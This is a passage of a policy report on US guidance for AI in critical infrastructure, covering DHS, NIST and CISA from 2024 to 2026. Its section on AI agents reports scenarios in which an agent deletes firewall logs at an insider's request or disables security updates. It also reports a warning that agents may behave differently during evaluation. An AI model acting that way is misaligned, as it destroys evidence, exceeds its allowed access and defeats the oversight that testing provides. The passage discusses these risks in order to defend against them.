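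The European Union has taken roughly the second course. Its AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical infrastructure. According to Morrison Foerster, suppliers must meet strict obligations, including adequate risk assessment, traceable results and human oversight, before putting such a system on the market. Companies still have to work out what these obligations mean for a particular system, so European operators may want Thacker's checklists too.

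General advice made sense for a document covering 16 sectors, particularly when the technology was changing quickly. A detailed checklist from April 2024 would have dealt mainly with predictive software and might have needed rewriting within a year or two. There was also a good case against requiring operators to adopt particular precautions, because the sector assessments had not established which risks were greatest. A regulator could easily have made a small water company spend its money on the wrong risks.

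On the other hand, an operator that skimps on testing keeps the savings, while its customers bear much of the harm if the power fails. Voluntary advice does little to change that. It also does little for a small town whose vendor refuses to share test results. A legal duty would require the vendor to share them.

The weak evidence is a poor reason to reject every kind of rule. Requiring operators to keep an inventory of their AI and record its failures would have produced some of the missing evidence. A rule also would not have to cover every system. Christopher Sledjeski's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure*, a paper from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, proposes ways to decide which safeguards should come first if Congress chooses to regulate.

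### The framework for the rest of the supply chain

Thacker had addressed his request partly to the new AI Safety and Security Board. On 14 November 2024, DHS released the "Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure", which it had developed with the Board. It contains voluntary recommendations for five groups. The examples below come from summaries by the law firm Alston & Bird and from Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*.

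| Group | Examples of its responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Scan for weaknesses or let customers do so; plan backups with customers that run critical services |
| AI developers | Check models for capabilities that could threaten infrastructure; test them in unusual conditions as well as normal ones |
| Operators | Involve people in decisions that could harm infrastructure; be open with the public about using AI to provide services |
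| Civil society | Help to develop practical standards; inform the public and policymakers about risks and benefits |
| Public sector | Use law and regulation to advance standards; fund programmes for responsible AI |

Civil society here includes universities and trade unions as well as charities. DHS divided the work into five areas: securing the environments where AI runs, designing models and systems, managing data, deploying AI, and monitoring its performance and effects. It kept the three risk categories from the April guidelines.

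DHS's main change was to address vendors directly. In April it had left operators to negotiate responsibilities with their vendors, but in November it asked developers to help infrastructure customers carry out their own risk assessments. The fictional water utility could cite this when asking whether its vendor had trained the pump-scheduling model on data from hotter cities. It could also ask the company hosting the model to plan for an outage, though either company could still refuse.

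Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas said that industry had been "intensely engaged" in the work and had made sure the advice was practical. He said all 23 members of the Board supported it, and he expected them to follow it and persuade others to do the same. Their support made it more likely that large companies would cooperate. But some of those companies were helping to write their own responsibilities, so the result probably asked for little that they strongly opposed.

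Morrison Foerster thought the recommendations might become an industry standard. It also called the November document the first AI framework specific to US critical infrastructure, although DHS had published the guidelines more than six months earlier. Its lawyers may have distinguished a framework from guidelines. Alston & Bird, by contrast, listed the guidelines among the earlier work that the framework was meant to complement.

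### What the revocation ended

Trump had promised before taking office to repeal Biden's Executive Order 14110, and he revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back as president. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind, as appropriate, anything that conflicted with the new administration's AI policy.

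Revoking the order did not by itself withdraw the guidelines DHS had already issued under it. They had no legal force, and operators could continue to use them. But the revocation removed the instruction to work towards making them mandatory. It also removed the requirement for yearly sector assessments, nine days before the anniversary of the first deadline.

GAO had expected a second round of assessments in January 2025, but its later updates do not record whether any agency delivered an assessment. According to GAO, DHS still promises better instructions for the assessments. This suggests that DHS has not abandoned them altogether, but it is weak evidence that anyone is still working on them.

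The Board lost its members on the day of the revocation, when Acting Secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all memberships of DHS advisory committees. A senator wrote to the new secretary, Kristi Noem, accepting that presidents may choose their own advisers but calling the dismissals "brash and shortsighted" because no replacements were ready (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2025). Noem then abolished the Board itself, effective 7 March (DHS, *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees*, 2025). The Board had lasted less than a year, though Mayorkas had hoped it would persist, and his plan for spreading the November framework depended on its members.

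Noem abolished seven other committees at the same time. Of these, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council probably mattered most to operators. *Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating with critical infrastructure partners* (Friedman, 2025) describes it as an important way for government and companies to work together on cybersecurity. According to Friedman, Noem thought all eight had fulfilled their purpose. That is hard to accept in the Board's case, because DHS had published its framework less than four months earlier and companies had barely had time to try it.

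### Has DHS kept the guidelines?

DHS's present position on the guidelines is unclear. An October 2025 copy of CISA's list of its own and joint AI publications omits them, though that does not mean DHS has withdrawn them. Their age cannot explain the omission, because one of the six listed publications, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, came out two weeks before the guidelines. A simpler explanation is that CISA listed only documents that carried its own name, and the guidelines carried DHS's.

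Later documents also omit the guidelines. In May 2026, CISA and its foreign partners published a guide to AI agents whose long further-reading list includes NIST's AI RMF and seven CISA resources, but not the guidelines. NIST's April 2026 concept note on AI in critical infrastructure does not mention them either, though it covers many of the same topics. If DHS still regarded the guidelines as its main advice to operators, these agencies would probably have mentioned them.

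It is also hard to tell how many operators followed the guidelines. No reporting system appears in the published accounts, so operators that adopted the guidelines had no obvious place to report it. Even an operator with an AI inventory and a testing programme might have taken both directly from NIST's framework rather than from the guidelines.

### NIST's planned profile

The most direct federal successor is the profile NIST announced on 7 April 2026. In the concept note, Sheh and Stanley plan for it to cover operational technology and industrial control systems as well as office computing. They want the profile to help operators tell developers and suppliers what they need from an AI system in terms specific enough to act on. An operator could then put a requirement in a contract and test whether the vendor had met it.

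One such requirement is deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Engineers can test a deterministic controller under a set of conditions and know that it will respond the same way next time. Many generative AI systems can give different answers to the same question, so one successful test is weaker evidence of how they will behave later.

Sheh and Stanley also describe monitoring systems that check for conditions outside their "verified regions of validity", the range within which someone has checked that they work. If the water utility has tested its model on days of up to 38°C, the system should warn staff on the first 40°C day that it is outside that range, instead of issuing a schedule as usual.

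Graceful degradation means that a system loses performance gradually when something goes wrong. If the utility lost its weather feed, for example, the system could switch to the average demand over the previous four weeks and tell the shift supervisor. Fail-safe operation means that when even this is impossible, the system must leave the equipment in a safe state. Sheh and Stanley give the example of robots and vehicles with a deterministic fail-safe controller, which can stop safely without relying on their AI.

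These ideas are more useful to an engineer than a general instruction to manage risk, but so far they are only a plan. NIST has invited operators, vendors and others to join a "community of interest" and comment on the work, according to its *Concept Note* page. It asked them where existing guidance is confusing, contradictory or missing. As of June 2026, neither that page nor NIST's main AI RMF page listed a draft of the profile.

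Meanwhile, NIST is revising the underlying framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In August 2026, NIST still described the revision as in progress. The deletions need not affect the four functions on which DHS built the guidelines, but they may matter more to a bank or hospital that uses the framework for advice on fair treatment.

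### Advice on AI agents

CISA has since turned to AI agents, which hardly feature in accounts of the 2024 guidelines. These are systems, usually built on large language models, that can plan a task and carry it out with other software without a person directing each step. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced a guide to using agents that it had written with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

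The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sorts the risks into five kinds: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, connections between agents and other systems, and gaps in accountability. In one of its scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad access to company devices so it can install security updates. An insider asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting records that investigators might have needed.

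In another example, with no attacker involved, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might turn off security updates because installing them requires a restart. It would be following its instructions in a way that nobody wanted. DHS's category of design and implementation failures is broad enough to include this, but an operator looking for broken sensors and bad data could easily miss it.

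Agents also make the guidelines' advice on testing harder to follow. The six agencies warn that an agent may behave differently during an evaluation, and that gaps in current methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. An agent that passes the water utility's tests may therefore act differently once it has access to the pumps. The utility's demand forecasting model does not have this problem because it would produce the same numbers in a test as in normal service.

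The agencies therefore focus largely on limiting the damage an agent can do. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. A person should approve any high-impact action, and people, not the agent, should decide in advance which actions those are. The guide also includes specific technical measures, such as credentials that expire when a job is finished. This is much closer to the practical help that Thacker had asked for two years earlier.

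The agencies' caution fits awkwardly with NIST's plans, however. Sheh and Stanley's examples of AI for infrastructure include an agent that responds to cyber incidents autonomously, within tested guardrails. This could mean disconnecting a control-room computer, which is not a low-risk task. The agencies link their caution to the immaturity of security practices and tests, so the two positions may converge as these improve. Until then, an operator considering such an agent would do better to follow the stricter advice, because an unnecessary disconnection could itself interrupt the service.

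The agencies also want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. If CISA applies that view to infrastructure generally, it has less reason to update a stand-alone document such as the guidelines.

### The position in late 2026

Geller (2026) reported in October, in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*, that AI has only a small place in the agency's latest strategic plan. The plan promises guidance based on data about organisations' dependence on outside suppliers. That guidance could help operators with AI vendors, but promising it is not a commitment to revise the guidelines.

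Trump has set up a White House task force to protect Americans from the cybersecurity risks of AI. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA has been absent from public discussions of the task force. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA may be contributing in private, but operators have less reason to look to it for advice on AI if the White House does not present it as part of the effort.

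In late November, a trade group for infrastructure operators urged chief executives to decide which assets matter most and to test how they would respond to and recover from a disruption (Geller, 2026, *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*). This is general security advice, but it resembles what DHS asked for under Govern and Manage.

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 3 December 2026, argues that operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks. It says that "few guardrails have emerged" to make sure that people understand and manage the worst of them. The preface does not mention the guidelines, so this is not a direct verdict on DHS's work, but it is an unfavourable judgement on the period in which the guidelines were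 supposed to help. Bob Kolasky is also a senior vice president at Exiger, which sells software for managing supply-chain risk, according to a note in his *From Code to Concrete*.

Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet; they have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The comparison is persuasive because utilities' equipment is expensive to replace, so a weakness installed now may remain for decades. AI could also make mistakes harder to undo than they were in the 1990s, because as it replaces workers, fewer people will be available to step in when it fails. Pendleton and colleagues therefore want safeguards in place before AI becomes too deeply embedded for operators to change course at a reasonable cost.
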